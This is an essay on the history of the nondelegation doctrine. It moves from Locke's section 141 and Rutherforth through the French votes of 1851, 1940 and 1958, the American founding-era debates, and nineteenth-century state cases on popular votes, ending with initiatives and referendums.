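Thomas Rutherforth, the English jurist who took section 141 to be about alienation, asked in the 1750s why the people, if they can grant lawmaking power, can't also grant the right to pass it on. Rutherforth was a professor of divinity at Cambridge and published his lectures as *Institutes of Natural Law* in two volumes, in 1754 and 1756, according to Wythepedia, an online encyclopedia about the American lawyer George Wythe. Many of the American founders read the book.

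Rutherforth, as Mortenson and Bagley explain, distinguishes how much power a ruler has from how he holds it. One man may own a field outright, while another has only the right to use it and cannot sell it. In the same way, a king may have complete power to make laws without owning that power. Rutherforth calls Locke's reasoning "decisive" and agrees that a plain grant of lawmaking power does not include a right to give it away. But he then asks whether the people could not "give a right of transferring that power" as well, and suggests that they could. The arrangement would probably have "many inconveniences", but he saw none that made it impossible. On his reading, section 141 describes a default that the people can override in the terms of their grant.

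Mortenson and Bagley doubt that this is the best reading of Locke, but his text gives it a good deal of support. In section 141 Locke infers the limit from what the people's grant "conveyed", and a different grant would convey something different. In section 243 he accepts that the people can authorize an assembly to provide its own successors. In section 132 he lets them give lawmaking power to a man and his heirs, so that nobody chooses the next lawmaker. If the people can adopt a rule of inheritance, it is hard to see why they can't adopt one that lets a king choose his successor.

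Locke has a stronger reply to an unlimited right of transfer. In section 243 the people give the assembly "Direction" as well as authority for providing successors, so they settle in advance how the next members get their seats, and they know that an assembly will still make the laws. A king with an unlimited right of transfer could give the country to a foreign prince or a trading company, on any terms he liked. His subjects would have agreed to live under whomever he picked, and perhaps under a form of government they had never considered. Locke requires in section 141 that the people's lawmakers be those "whom they have Chosen", and it is difficult to describe the king's pick that way.

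Comparing lawmaking power to a field also makes it sound too much like property. Locke holds in section 149 that rulers have their power in trust. A trustee who may appoint a replacement can't give him the money as a gift, because the replacement takes on the duties along with it. Likewise, whoever receives lawmaking power with the people's permission must use it for their good and can forfeit it for the same abuses as the previous holder. So Rutherforth is probably right that the people can authorize a transfer, but on Locke's principles they could not make anyone the owner of the power to govern them.

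Thomas Jefferson may have assumed that popular approval mattered in this way. During the revolutionary war, members of Virginia's legislature proposed creating a dictator. In a passage that Mortenson and Bagley quote, Jefferson attacked the idea of legislators transferring their powers to others "without consulting the people". He didn't say there what would follow if the legislators had consulted the people.

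### The French plebiscite of December 1851

Louis-Napoleon Bonaparte, a nephew of Napoleon, won the French presidency in 1848. The constitution gave him a four-year term and barred him from serving two in a row. In July 1851 a proposal to revise the constitution won a majority in the National Assembly, but not the required three-quarters. On 2 December he declared the Assembly dissolved, and soldiers occupied its building. More than 200 deputies met elsewhere in Paris and voted to remove him from office, and troops arrested them.

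On 20 and 21 December he put a proposal to the country's adult men. It declared that the French people wished to keep him in authority and delegated to him the powers he needed to establish a constitution. About 7.4 million voted yes and about 640,000 voted no. The proposal required the constitution to follow five points he had announced on 2 December: a head of state with a ten-year term, ministers who depended on him alone, a council to prepare laws, an elected legislature to debate and vote on them, and a second chamber of eminent men. He issued the constitution on 14 January 1852 without a vote on the finished text. Voters approved a hereditary empire in another plebiscite that November, and he became Napoleon III.

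In section 155, Locke writes that an executive who uses force to stop the legislature from meeting is at war with the people, who may use force to restore it. Similarly, under the French constitution of 1848, a president who dissolved the Assembly committed high treason and lost his office, and citizens had a duty to refuse to obey him.

Oddly, this makes the plebiscite easier to defend. If Louis-Napoleon had overthrown the legislative, the government had dissolved, and the people were free to set up another, whether by restoring the Assembly or by choosing him. Locke would have objected that they were not free to refuse, since under section 198 only free consent could give a usurper a right to obedience. In December 1851 more than a third of France's departments were under martial law and the government controlled the press. The authorities arrested more than 26,000 people in the crackdown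 after the coup. A voter who opposed the president had no other lawmaker to vote for, and could easily have doubted that a majority of no votes would remove him.

Even a free vote would have been a problem, because the voters were giving one man the power to make legislators, much as Rutherforth imagined. The five points limited him by requiring an elected legislature and an end date for his own term, but they left out nearly everything a voter would have needed to know about how much power that legislature would have. The constitution he wrote let only the president propose laws. It is doubtful that a vote for the five points was also a vote for this rule, and he could have settled the matter by holding another vote.

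### The French parliament's vote of July 1940

Germany defeated France in June 1940. Marshal Philippe Pétain, a hero of the First World War, became prime minister on 16 June and sought an armistice. On 10 July the two chambers of parliament, sitting together at Vichy, voted by 569 to 80 to give his government all powers to issue a new constitution. The law said that the nation would ratify the constitution, but Pétain never put one to the nation. On 11 July he made himself head of state, took over the power to make laws until new chambers existed, and adjourned the old ones.

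This is very close to what Locke forbade in section 141, though the vote had a legal defence. Under the constitutional laws of 1875, the two chambers sitting together could revise the constitution, so they already had some power to change who made the laws. They had also followed the procedure, because each chamber had voted separately the day before that a revision was needed. René Cassin, a jurist who had joined Charles de Gaulle in London, argued in December 1940 that the vote was void because the chambers could revise the constitution but could not delegate that power. Locke had made the same kind of argument about ordinary lawmaking.

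De Gaulle's provisional government took a similar view. In an ordinance of 9 August 1944, it stated that the Republic had never ceased to exist in law, and it declared void the constitutional and legislative acts issued on the French mainland after 16 June 1940. That date is more than three weeks before the vote at Vichy, so the government was not relying on the defects of the vote alone. It also required an express finding that a particular act was void, and left the others in force for the time being. Locke says little about the practical difficulty of treating all such acts as void. If nobody owes obedience to an unauthorized lawmaker, four years of rules on rents and wages have no authority, even though millions of people have arranged their lives around them.

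Pétain was popular in the summer of 1940 and might well have won a referendum. That doesn't justify the transfer on Locke's principles, because section 198 requires consent that people have actually given. The promise to ask them later doesn't justify it either, because Pétain was making laws from 11 July, and a later vote could at best have authorized the laws that came after it.

In June 1958, with the army in revolt in Algeria, the French parliament again handed over the drafting of a constitution. It authorized de Gaulle's government to write one within five stated principles, and this time the text could take effect only if voters approved it. About four-fifths of them approved it in September. De Gaulle had chosen the moment and offered no alternative, but the voters could read the whole constitution before they voted.

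## Did the American founders adopt Locke's rule?

Several prominent Americans repeated Locke's rule in the eighteenth century, and members of the early Congresses sometimes objected that a bill would hand lawmaking to the President. But the same Congresses gave officials wide powers, mostly without complaint. Lawyers still argue about this record because of originalism, the view that the Constitution keeps the meaning it had at its adoption. If Americans in 1788 understood that Congress could not delegate lawmaking, an originalist judge should enforce that rule today. The text of the Constitution doesn't settle the question, because it gives the federal legislative powers to Congress but doesn't specify whether Congress may let anyone else use them.

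Wurman thinks the founding generation accepted Locke's rule and disagreed only about how it applied to particular bills. Mortenson and Bagley think there was no such rule. Neither account fits the evidence very well. Many politicians evidently believed that Congress could not hand over all of its lawmaking power, but they had no agreed way to tell when a statute delegated too much, and they seem to have raised the principle mostly against bills they already disliked.

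### Before the Constitution

In 1764 the Massachusetts lawyer James Otis published *The Rights of the British Colonies Asserted and Proved*, a pamphlet against Parliament's claim to tax the colonies. He copied Locke's section 141 almost word for word, and also wrote more briefly of lawmakers that "their whole power is not transferable". He might have meant that they couldn't transfer any of it, or only that they couldn't transfer all of it. Otis wasn't discussing officials who make rules under a statute, so his pamphlet is good evidence that Americans knew Locke's rule, but not of how broadly they applied it.

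Jefferson's attack on proposals for a dictator, in his *Notes on the State of Virginia*, raises a similar problem. Members of the state's House of Delegates proposed one in 1776 and again in 1781, when by Jefferson's account the proposal failed by only a few votes. The dictator would have held "every power legislative, executive and judiciary", including power over life and death. Mortenson and Bagley treat Jefferson's protest as an objection to giving power away for good. But a wartime dictator would presumably have stepped down after the war, so Jefferson probably didn't think a transfer had to be permanent to be wrong. However, he was condemning the surrender of all power to one man, and someone could agree with him and still allow a customs officer to write rules.

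A veto in New York is closer to the modern dispute. In 1780 the state's legislature passed a bill to give a committee of public safety some legislative and executive powers. Wurman reports that the council that reviewed bills vetoed it because the state constitution vested lawmaking power in the Senate and Assembly, and that power "cannot by them be delegated to others". Mortenson and Bagley say they found only two hints of a legal objection to delegation before the Constitution was ratified. Both objections failed, and neither was the New York veto.

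One of their two examples came from Thomas Burke, a North Carolina delegate to the Continental Congress. In 1777 he criticized the Articles of Confederation, the first national constitution, for letting state legislatures give Congress a say over their taxes. He argued that if legislatures could delegate the power to tax to anyone, they could delegate it to a governor and make him absolute. He compared such a delegation to an assembly appointing substitutes to enact its laws. The states adopted the Articles despite his objection.

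### Objections in Congress, 1789 to 1800

In 1789 James Madison proposed an amendment providing that no branch of the federal government could exercise the powers vested in another. Roger Sherman of Connecticut thought it unnecessary because the Constitution had already assigned each branch its business. Madison agreed, but thought the public would like the amendment and that it might clear up some doubts. A third member called it "subversive of the Constitution". The House passed the amendment, but the Senate debated it behind closed doors and struck it out.

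Wurman sees this as modest evidence for a nondelegation rule, and he admits that some members may have voted for the amendment because they thought the Constitution unclear. The evidence may be even weaker, because the amendment would have stopped the President from using legislative power but didn't define that power. Anyone who thought, as Mortenson and Bagley do, that making rules under a statute is a way of executing it could have voted for Madison's amendment and continued to delegate.

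The House debated delegation more directly in 1791, over a bill that listed, town by town, the roads the mail would travel. Theodore Sedgwick of Massachusetts moved to replace the list with whatever route the President chose. Samuel Livermore of New Hampshire replied that members could not properly delegate a power "which they were themselves appointed to exercise". John Page of Virginia said that if the House could leave the post office to the President, it could leave him all its other business, and members might as well adjourn. Madison thought that "alienating the powers of the House" would violate the Constitution. Sedgwick answered that he only wanted Congress to settle the principle and leave the details to the executive, but the House rejected his motion.

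Wurman counts at least five members, and possibly seven, who objected on constitutional grounds. Mortenson and Bagley count two, Page and Madison, and think the others were complaining about bad policy. Wurman is surely right about Livermore, whose argument is nearly the one Locke makes in section 141. Thomas Hartley of Pennsylvania is harder to classify. He said that if members proved bad at choosing roads, they might have to give the task to the executive, or seek an amendment if the Constitution didn't allow that. This suggests he didn't know whether there was a rule against it.

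The law Congress finally passed makes the objectors look less strict. It named the main roads, starting with a line from Wiscasset in Maine to Savannah in Georgia, but it let the Postmaster General decide where to put post offices and add other roads by contracts of up to eight years. Wurman reasonably regards these powers as details, since Congress had settled the network, but anyone who really thought that only Congress could establish a post road should have objected to the contracts too. Members also had a political reason to list the roads themselves, because a post road was valuable to their districts.

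Members of Congress raised the issue again in 1798, when war with France looked likely. One bill let the President raise an army of up to 10,000 men if he found it necessary. Albert Gallatin of Pennsylvania asked why Congress could not also delegate its power to tax if it could delegate its power to raise an army, but the bill passed.

Wurman emphasizes that opponents answered such objections by defending the particular bill, and that at most one member ever claimed that Congress could delegate as it liked. That was Representative Bourne, who said in the post roads debate that Congress could establish roads "by themselves or by any other person". Robert Goodloe Harper of South Carolina may have been a second. In August 1798 notes on his opponents' arguments, which Mortenson and Bagley quote in a footnote, Jefferson recorded Harper as holding that because the Constitution left taxes to the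 discretion of Congress, Congress could leave them to the discretion of the President. Jefferson was not a neutral reporter, but if he was accurate, Harper accepted the conclusion that Gallatin had offered as absurd.

The Alien Friends Act, also of 1798, let the President expel any foreigner he judged dangerous to the country's peace and safety. Edward Livingston of New York protested that the President alone would decide "what acts, what words, what thoughts or looks" made someone guilty. At least one other member made a similar complaint. According to Mortenson and Bagley, most of the debate was about whether the act was wise and which clause of the Constitution gave Congress power to pass it.

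Madison developed Livingston's point in his *Report of 1800*, which he wrote for the Virginia legislature. He conceded that it might be hard to say where legislative power ends, but argued that a statute must contain enough "details, definitions, and rules" to count as a law, especially when it threatens someone's liberty. If a general grant of authority were enough, a legislature could transfer its whole power, and "proclamations might become substitutes for laws".

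Mortenson and Bagley call Madison's argument idiosyncratic. But he had said something similar in 1791, and Virginia's House of Delegates adopted the report, so he was not alone in this view. The report was also a party document, written to attack a law the other party had passed.

Madison's test differs from Locke's, although his phrase "legislative trust" sounds like Locke. Madison asks how much a statute leaves for someone else to decide, while Locke asks in section 141 whether the people chose the lawmaker. Madison's test is more useful to a judge, because almost every grant of power to an official comes in a statute that the chosen legislature passed.

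### What the early Congresses delegated

Mortenson and Bagley's strongest evidence comes from the laws that Congress passed during these arguments. In 1789 it renewed the Northwest Ordinance, which set up a government for the land north-west of the Ohio River. Until the settlers had an assembly, a governor and judges could adopt whatever civil and criminal laws of the original states they thought suitable, unless Congress disapproved. In 1795 Governor Arthur St. Clair and two judges met in Cincinnati and adopted a code that covered wills, taverns, gambling and trespassing animals, and punished petty theft with whipping.

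Wurman answers that a territory had its own government and so did not use the legislative power of the United States. Mortenson and Bagley reply that the Constitution gives Congress power over the territories just as it does over commerce, and that they have found nobody from the period who drew Wurman's distinction. His distinction also would not have done much to satisfy Locke's rule, because the settlers had to obey lawmakers they hadn't chosen, though they hadn't elected Congress either.

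The Patent Act of 1790 is a better test, because it applied throughout the country and restricted what private people could make and sell. Congress let a board made up of the Attorney General and the Secretaries of State and War grant patents. Any two of them could approve a patent if they thought the invention "sufficiently useful and important", and they chose how long it would last, up to fourteen years. Congress didn't define "useful" or "important", so the officials had to work out what the words meant.

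Jefferson, who served on this board as Secretary of State, later recalled some of the rules it had adopted. The board would not grant a patent for a new use of an old device, such as raising wheat with a chain pump designed for water. It also would not grant one for a change of material, such as making a ploughshare of cast iron instead of wrought iron, or for a mere change of shape. Mortenson and Bagley regard these as general rules about private rights that Congress never enacted.

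In reply, Wurman doubts that the board ever formally issued the rules. He also suggests that a patent is a privilege the government may choose to offer, so Congress could leave more to officials on patents than on rights people already had. He adds that Congress itself decided the biggest questions, including whether to have patents at all, though he concedes that it left some important ones open.

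The point about privileges works for an inventor who is refused a patent, but it is less convincing for his competitors, who lose the freedom to build a machine for up to fourteen years because two officials think it important. Still, Congress had given the board a standard, and Jefferson's rules seem to be an attempt to apply it, so Madison could have defended the act without much difficulty.

Wurman calls the direct tax of 1798 the clearest challenge to his view. The law professor Nicholas Parrillo chose to study it because the usual grounds for dismissing early delegations don't apply. It didn't involve foreign affairs or government benefits, and it took money from property owners across the country. Congress wanted $2 million, which the Constitution required it to divide among the states by population. Within each state, owners paid 50 cents for every enslaved person and a tax on houses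 at rates Congress had fixed. A tax on land covered the rest of the state's share.

Congress left the valuations to officials. Assessors had to decide what each house and piece of land was "worth in money", and owners could appeal. A board of commissioners in each state could then raise or lower all the valuations in a district by whatever percentage seemed "just and equitable". Because each state's total tax was fixed, these changes shifted tax from some people to others.

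Suppose a state's landowners still owed $40,000 in total, and assessors had valued the land in each of its two districts at $10 million. Each district would pay $20,000. If the board decided that the first district's assessors had been too lenient and raised its valuations by half, that district would owe $24,000 and the other $16,000.

Parrillo concludes that Congress gave federal officials broad discretion over private rights. Wurman replies that Congress had already decided the most contested question, whether to tax houses separately so that rich townspeople would pay more than farmers. He thinks the valuations were largely questions of fact, and that the boards' power was meant to correct local assessors who favoured their neighbours. The Treasury Secretary described the boards' task as equalizing the valuations.

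Wurman is right that this is quite different from letting the boards decide what to tax. But Parrillo anticipated the argument about facts. If deciding what adjustment is "just and equitable" counts as finding a fact, an agency that decides what level of pollution is "safe" might be finding a fact too. A nondelegation rule would still exist, but it would have much less force.

Chabot (2021), in *The Lost History of Delegation at the Founding*, also argues that the history contradicts a strict rule. One of his main examples is a pair of 1790 laws that let the President borrow up to $12 million to refinance foreign debt and $2 million for domestic debt. The foreign loans had to be on terms "advantageous to the United States", but Congress didn't specify how low the new interest rate had to be or which loans to repay first. Wurman answers that Congress could not have known what terms lenders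 would accept. A representative made much the same point at the time, saying that members need not "turn borrowers themselves".

Congress gave away more when it regulated trade with Native nations. In 1790 it banned this trade for anyone without a federal licence. Wurman accepts that officials had complete discretion over who got a licence, and that this was a power over private conduct. He explains this discretion by pointing to the President's own powers over treaties and the military, since a dishonest trader could start a war. The same explanation could cover a 1794 act that let the President ban ships from leaving American ports when Congress was not in session, whenever he thought public safety required it.

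Each of these explanations is plausible on its own, but together they set aside territories, privileges, findings of fact and dealings with foreigners, which were a large part of what the federal government did in the 1790s. Mortenson and Bagley complain that lawyers have worked backwards to some of these exceptions, which nobody stated at the time. The complaint is fair, but it doesn't prove there was no rule. Congress never passed a law in these years that simply told the President to regulate commerce as he saw fit, so nobody found out how members would have reacted to one.

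Both sides also rely on silence. Mortenson and Bagley stress that members who constantly fought over the Constitution did not object to these delegations, though Representative William Smith seems to have objected to the borrowing bill of 1790 on nondelegation grounds. Wurman stresses that when somebody did object, hardly anyone denied the principle, though Bourne and probably Harper did. We also can't tell much from silence in the Senate, which met in secret in its first years.

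### The first Supreme Court cases

The Supreme Court first faced the question in *Cargo of the Brig Aurora v. United States* (1813). Congress had let a ban on trade with Britain and France expire in 1810, but had provided for its revival. If one country stopped violating American trading rights and the President proclaimed this, the other would have three months to do the same, or the ban would revive against it. Madison, by then President, proclaimed that France had complied. Customs officers later seized the *Aurora*'s cargo, which had come from Liverpool.

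The owner's lawyer argued that Congress "could not transfer the legislative power to the President". The Court upheld the seizure and saw no reason why Congress should not revive a law "either expressly or conditionally". Mortenson and Bagley note that the Court rejected the lawyer's argument without really answering it. Wurman adopts the reading that Congress had made the law and the President had only reported the fact that triggered it.

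Wurman's reading fits the word "conditionally" better. But the Court didn't say what would have happened if Congress had left the decision itself to Madison, so the case does little to establish a rule against doing that. The fact he reported also required judgment. France had promised to lift its restrictions but kept seizing American ships, so Madison had to decide whether the promise was good enough.

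Chief Justice John Marshall said more about delegation in *Wayman v. Southard* (1825), which concerned the power of federal courts to change their own procedures. He wrote that Congress could not delegate powers that were "strictly and exclusively legislative", but that it could delegate other "powers which the legislature may rightfully exercise itself". Congress had to regulate "important subjects" entirely by itself, but on matters "of less interest" it could lay down a general provision and let others "fill up the details". Marshall admitted that nobody had drawn the exact line between the two kinds of subject.

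Mortenson and Bagley think Marshall meant only that Congress could not permanently cut itself out of lawmaking. That would explain why he immediately added that Congress could delegate powers it might have used itself. Wurman thinks Marshall was separating powers that only Congress may use from powers that it may either use or delegate, such as the power to write rules of court.

Wurman has the better reading. If Marshall had cared only about permanent surrender, he would have had no reason to sort subjects by importance, because Congress can take back power over an important subject as easily as over a trivial one. He was also answering a lawyer who had argued that Congress could not delegate the making of court procedure, not that Congress had given the power away forever. But Marshall's remarks were not necessary to the decision, and he made them in 1825, 37 years after ratification, so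 they are much better evidence of what lawyers thought then than of what voters approved in 1788.

### Is Locke evidence of what the Constitution means?

Even if the founders had a nondelegation rule, they may not have got it from Locke. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that Locke was their source in his dissent in *Gundy v. United States* (2019), a Supreme Court case about delegation. He quoted section 141 at length and described Locke as one of the thinkers who most influenced the framers on the separation of powers.

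In *John Locke, Justice Gorsuch, and Gundy v. United States*, Primus (2019) points out that Gorsuch's opinion has 107 footnotes but cites no authority for this claim. Drawing on the historians John Dunn and Mark Goldie, Primus argues that Locke's early fame came mostly from his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, which isn't about politics. Americans grew interested in the *Two Treatises* in the decade before 1776, when they wanted a case for revolution. Their interest in Locke fell sharply after independence, when they needed to build a government.

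Locke also divided power differently from the framers. He named legislative, executive and "federative" (foreign affairs) powers but no separate judicial power, and he wanted the same people to hold the executive and federative powers. The Constitution has independent courts and splits foreign affairs between Congress and the President. Havasy, Macey and Richardson (2023), in *Against Political Theory in Constitutional Interpretation*, add that Locke made the legislature supreme over the other powers, whereas the framers feared an overbearing legislature and set up three equal branches. They argue that judges should presume Locke irrelevant unless someone can show that Americans agreed on the relevant part of his theory in an actual constitutional debate.

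Havasy and colleagues also quote founders who criticized Locke. Locke had helped to draft a constitution for Carolina that put eight proprietors in charge, and John Adams mocked it as a "signal absurdity". In 1793 Madison wrote that Locke's chapter on prerogative, the executive's power to act without a law, showed a philosopher's reason "clouded by the royalism of the Englishman".

These quotations don't show that Adams or Madison rejected section 141. Adams was attacking a different document, and Madison was attacking Locke for trusting the executive too much, which is no reason to reject the section. The differences between Locke's scheme and the Constitution don't clearly weaken it either. Locke applies its rule to every form of government, and if even a supreme legislature cannot appoint another lawmaker, it would be strange if a more limited one could. Primus and Havasy and colleagues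 make a stronger objection when they ask for proof that Americans built this argument into their Constitution.

Wurman relies mainly on the words that founding-era speakers used. Livermore said "delegate", Madison said "alienating", and John Vining of Delaware said that nothing in the Constitution implied that the power over post roads "should be transferred to the President". All three were discussing the same motion, which a later Congress could have repealed. In 1810 Representative John Jackson said of legislative power that Congress "cannot transfer it". This is good evidence against Mortenson and Bagley that these men did not use "transfer" only for giving power away permanently, whatever Locke meant by the word.

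The speeches Wurman quotes are weaker evidence of Locke's influence. "Transfer" was an ordinary English word, and in the quoted passages the speakers appeal to the Constitution and don't name Locke. Havasy and colleagues could also reply that many of the speakers lost, so their speeches show that the idea was familiar but not that Americans had agreed on it. At most, the evidence shows that Otis drew directly on Locke before independence, and that some later politicians reasoned in a similar way about the Constitution, in which the people granted certain powers to Congress.

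A defender of the nondelegation doctrine could rely on the law of agency alone, without Locke. *Non Potest Delegari* (Kreft 2025) tries to do this by rebuilding the doctrine on common-law agency principles. Its title comes from the Latin maxim against delegating a delegated power.

There is little evidence of the maxim in early American government. The earliest example that Mortenson and Bagley found is from 1803, when the Virginia jurist St. George Tucker used it to predict that Congress would probably never set up a local legislature for the capital. Congress had already given Washington's mayor and council wide powers in 1802. But the idea is older than Tucker's use of the Latin maxim. Burke argued from agency in 1777 when he complained about an assembly appointing substitutes, and Livermore also argued from agency in 1791.

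But agency law would not necessarily produce a strict rule. It has long let agents delegate routine tasks while keeping the decisions that call for their own judgment. A judge applying it to Congress would still have to decide which choices the voters had trusted their representatives to make personally, which is roughly the line Marshall said nobody had drawn.

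## Have American courts accepted a popular vote as a cure for delegation?

In the 1840s and 1850s, several state legislatures passed laws that would take effect only if voters approved them. Courts in Delaware, Pennsylvania and New York struck these laws down, ruling that legislators couldn't pass a choice back to the voters who had trusted them to make it. Courts later became much more willing to uphold such laws, but on the ground that the legislature hadn't delegated lawmaking. They didn't hold that voters could approve an otherwise invalid delegation.

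### The liquor and school votes

In February 1847, after many petitions against alcohol, Delaware's legislature let each county vote on whether to keep licensing its sale. New Castle County voted against licences that April. John Foster was renting a tavern there from Edward Rice for $700 a year, or $500 if the local judges lost their authority to recommend people for liquor licences. Foster paid a quarter's rent at the lower rate, and Rice sued him for the other $50.

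In *Rice v. Foster* (1847), Delaware's highest court unanimously held the act void. Chief Justice Booth wrote that lawmaking is a trust requiring judgment, so legislators could not transfer it, "not even to the whole people of the State". In his view, the people had given that power to the General Assembly and could move it only by amending the constitution through its prescribed procedure. Booth cited Edmund Burke and Madison but not Locke, and his opinion owes at least as much to a fear of democracy as to any theory of agency. He thought passion and demagogues would sway voters, and he cited revolutionary France as a warning.

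Judge Harrington made a better argument in his opinion, which is included in Gillman, Graber and Whittington's (2013) edition of the case. Everyone agreed that the legislature could not create a crime on condition that the governor consented. Harrington asked why a county's voters should be treated differently, since they had no more legislative power than the governor. He added that the people had agreed to obey their representatives, but not the majority of a single county. This is close to Locke's argument from consent.

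Pennsylvania's act of 1846 let voters in the townships, boroughs and wards of certain counties decide each year whether to allow liquor sales. In *Parker v. Commonwealth* (1847), the state's Supreme Court reversed a man's conviction under the act by three votes to two. Justice Bell relied on the maxim that a delegated power cannot be delegated, and quoted Madison and Thomas Paine but not Locke. He thought the people could change their constitution but were "unequal to an ordinary act of legislation". He also thought they could amend the constitution to take over ordinary lawmaking themselves, though he didn't expect that they ever would.

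Both acts relied on local votes, so one could object that a small part of the people had acted for the whole. New York's free school act of 1849 avoided this problem by asking voters across the state whether it should become law. In *Barto v. Himrod* (1853), the state's highest court held that the act was void even if a majority had voted for it. New York's constitution required a popular vote on laws that created public debt, and the court inferred that the people had kept no other direct share in lawmaking. The leading opinion used the example of a hypothetical law that would take effect only if the attorney general or the Catholic archbishop certified that it should. The court reasoned that if the legislature couldn't leave the decision to one man, it couldn't leave it to the whole people either.

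Neither opinion in the case mentions Locke, and the comparison with the archbishop doesn't fit section 141 very well. Locke would object to an archbishop making laws because the people hadn't chosen him, an objection that makes little sense when the people themselves make the laws. The New York rule is closer to his claim in section 243 that the people cannot resume lawmaking while the government lasts.

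### Could legislators give the power back?

A lower New York court had considered the same school act two years earlier, in *Thorne v. Cramer* (1851). The act's defenders argued that representatives get their power from the voters and may therefore return it. Justice Barculo replied that voters give a legislator his office, but his power comes from the constitution. A legislator can resign and let the voters elect somebody else, but his resignation doesn't let them make laws. Barculo thought the act would have been void even if every voter in the state had supported it.

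This is a good answer to the voters of one district, but a weaker one to the whole people, who had adopted the constitution only five years before. Barculo's better argument is that the minority had consented to laws the legislature passed by the constitution's procedures, not to whatever a majority wanted at the polls. Those procedures gave the minority some protection because, as the concurring opinion in *Barto v. Himrod* points out, legislators can discuss and amend a bill, while voters can only accept or reject it whole.

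If Barculo is right, a legislature can't release the people from their promise to leave lawmaking to it, because the promise also protects people who expect to lose a popular vote, and the legislature has no authority to waive that protection for them.

### A law that depends on a vote

Pennsylvania's Supreme Court changed its mind in 1873 in *Commonwealth ex rel. McClain v. Locke*, which lawyers call Locke's Appeal after one of the litigants, not the philosopher. An act of 1871 let voters in one ward of Philadelphia decide every three years whether anyone could get a licence to sell alcohol there. Justice Agnew agreed that a legislature cannot delegate the power to make a law, but held that it can make a law whose operation depends on a fact that someone else determines. In his view, the legislature had already decided what would follow from either result, and the voters only told it whether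 the ward wanted licences.

Agnew compared the voters to a judge who decides whether an area needs another tavern. The decision determines whether the applicant gets a licence, but nobody thinks the judge has made a law. Agnew also pointed out that since 1847 Pennsylvania's courts had upheld local votes on moving a county seat, buying railway stock and joining outlying districts to Pittsburgh.

The "fact" the voters determined was their own opinion about whether there should be licences, which looks a lot like the decision itself. The New York court had anticipated this problem in 1853. It accepted that a law may depend on a later event that makes the law more or less useful, but thought that a vote did not change whether free schools were a good idea. Justice Sharswood, dissenting from Agnew's decision, thought that if a legislature let each county vote on the death penalty for murder, that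 would plainly be lawmaking.

Agnew's argument works better for alcohol, because a ban that most local people oppose may be impossible to enforce. Chief Justice Read also dissented, but his evidence supports Agnew on this point. He cited an article reporting that people could buy liquor in about 2,000 places in Boston despite a state ban, and that prohibition succeeded only where most people wanted it. So public opinion can affect whether a liquor law is useful, but it's harder to say the same about the punishment for murder.

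Even if Agnew was right, his reasoning doesn't help a legislature that wants to appoint another lawmaker. Suppose it passed an act letting a duke make the state's laws if a majority of voters agreed. On Agnew's view, the vote would only trigger the act, and all of the act's authority would come from the legislature. If the legislature had no power to make the duke a lawmaker by itself, a vote wouldn't give it that power. Booth would have rejected the vote as well as the act. Although the two judges disagreed about liquor votes, an ordinary vote couldn't cure an invalid transfer under either judge's argument.

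Later courts mostly sided with Agnew on local votes. In *State v. Briggs*, a state court said *Rice v. Foster* and similar decisions were "no longer regarded as authority". Yet *Legislative Power May Not Be Delegated*, part of an older legal textbook, cites *Rice v. Foster* for the rule that a statute's validity cannot depend on a popular vote unless the state constitution provides for one. The disagreement may be smaller than it sounds, since *State v. Briggs* concerned local votes and the textbook states a general rule about statutes.

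### Cooley's maxim and what courts did with it

Thomas Cooley, a Michigan judge and law professor, gave the rule against delegation its best-known American wording in his treatise *Constitutional Limitations* (1868). He called it "one of the settled maxims in constitutional law" and wrote that the authority to make laws must stay where the sovereign power had put it "until the constitution itself is changed". This closely resembles Locke's restatement of his rule in section 142. Whittington and Iuliano, in *The Myth of the Nondelegation Doctrine* (2017), also connect section 141 with a later passage in which Cooley says that the people entrusted lawmaking to the legislature's own wisdom and judgment.

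Locke based his rule on consent, whereas Cooley presented it as something courts had already settled. Cooley wrote in the preface to his shorter manual of 1880 that he had given "mere theories" very little attention. A judge could now cite the rule without defending Locke's account of how governments begin. But Cooley's version depends more on the text of a constitution, and he says openly that changing the constitution can move the power.

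Judges also drew the rule from the Latin maxim about delegated power. Duff and Whiteside (1929) think the maxim owed much of its influence to Joseph Story, a Supreme Court justice who stated it in his textbook on the law of agency. Barculo cited that book in 1851.

Courts stated the rule against delegation far more often than they enforced it. Whittington and Iuliano collected more than 2,000 federal and state challenges to delegations from before 1940, every one they could find, and concluded that judges rarely struck down a statute on this ground. They say the doctrine never seriously limited what legislatures delegated. The liquor and school cases were exceptions, and they concerned votes by the public, not grants of power to officials.

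The low success rate of these challenges doesn't prove that the doctrine had no effect, because legislatures may have avoided passing statutes they expected courts to strike down. In 1851, while judges were still disagreeing about New York's first free school act, the legislature passed a new one without a popular vote. But if legislatures had been very cautious, it would be hard to explain why there were more than 2,000 challenges, most of them unsuccessful.

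State courts have since become stricter. Iuliano and Whittington, in *The Nondelegation Doctrine* (2017), studied more than 1,000 challenges and found that the doctrine has thrived in state courts since the 1930s. By their count, state courts use it to strike down about ten statutes a year, a figure Silver cites in *Nondelegation in the States* (2022). Postell, in *The Myth of the State Nondelegation Doctrines* (2022), is more sceptical about how strong these doctrines are.

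Silver shows that state judges use the rule in unexpected places. Kentucky's Supreme Court has used it to stop juries from deciding whether to treat an offence as a misdemeanour or a felony. It also struck down a law that let a commission of legislators act for the whole legislature during a recess. The commission's members were all elected lawmakers, but the people had given the power to the full assembly.

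Courts in a handful of states have also struck down popular votes in certain circumstances. Silver groups these votes with grants to private parties and foreign governments, as transfers of power outside the government. He explains such cases by arguing that self-government requires that only the government use governmental power. That makes sense for a grant to a company, but it's a little strange for a popular vote, because the voters are the people whose self-government is being protected.

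### How voters gained a share of lawmaking

Many states settled the question by amending their constitutions. Bell had been right that this would take a constitutional change, though he had not expected the people to make one. South Dakota was the first, in 1898, and Oregon's voters approved a similar amendment in 1902 by about eleven votes to one. These amendments created the initiative, which lets voters propose and pass laws, and the referendum, which lets them approve or reject laws the legislature has passed. About half the states now have at least one of these procedures.

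Where a constitution reserves this power to the voters, a vote on a law isn't a delegation by the legislature, because the voters are using a power of their own. Booth would still have objected, because he thought the federal Constitution's guarantee of a republican form of government to every state prevented a state from becoming a democracy, even by amending its own constitution. A telephone company made a similar argument against an Oregon tax that voters had passed by initiative. In 1912 the US Supreme Court declined to rule on the argument, holding that the question belonged to Congress.

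A statute that voters pass by initiative must obey the state constitution, just as the legislature's statutes must. A statute making the duke the state's lawmaker would conflict with the clause that gives the legislature its power, so voters would have to amend that clause too.

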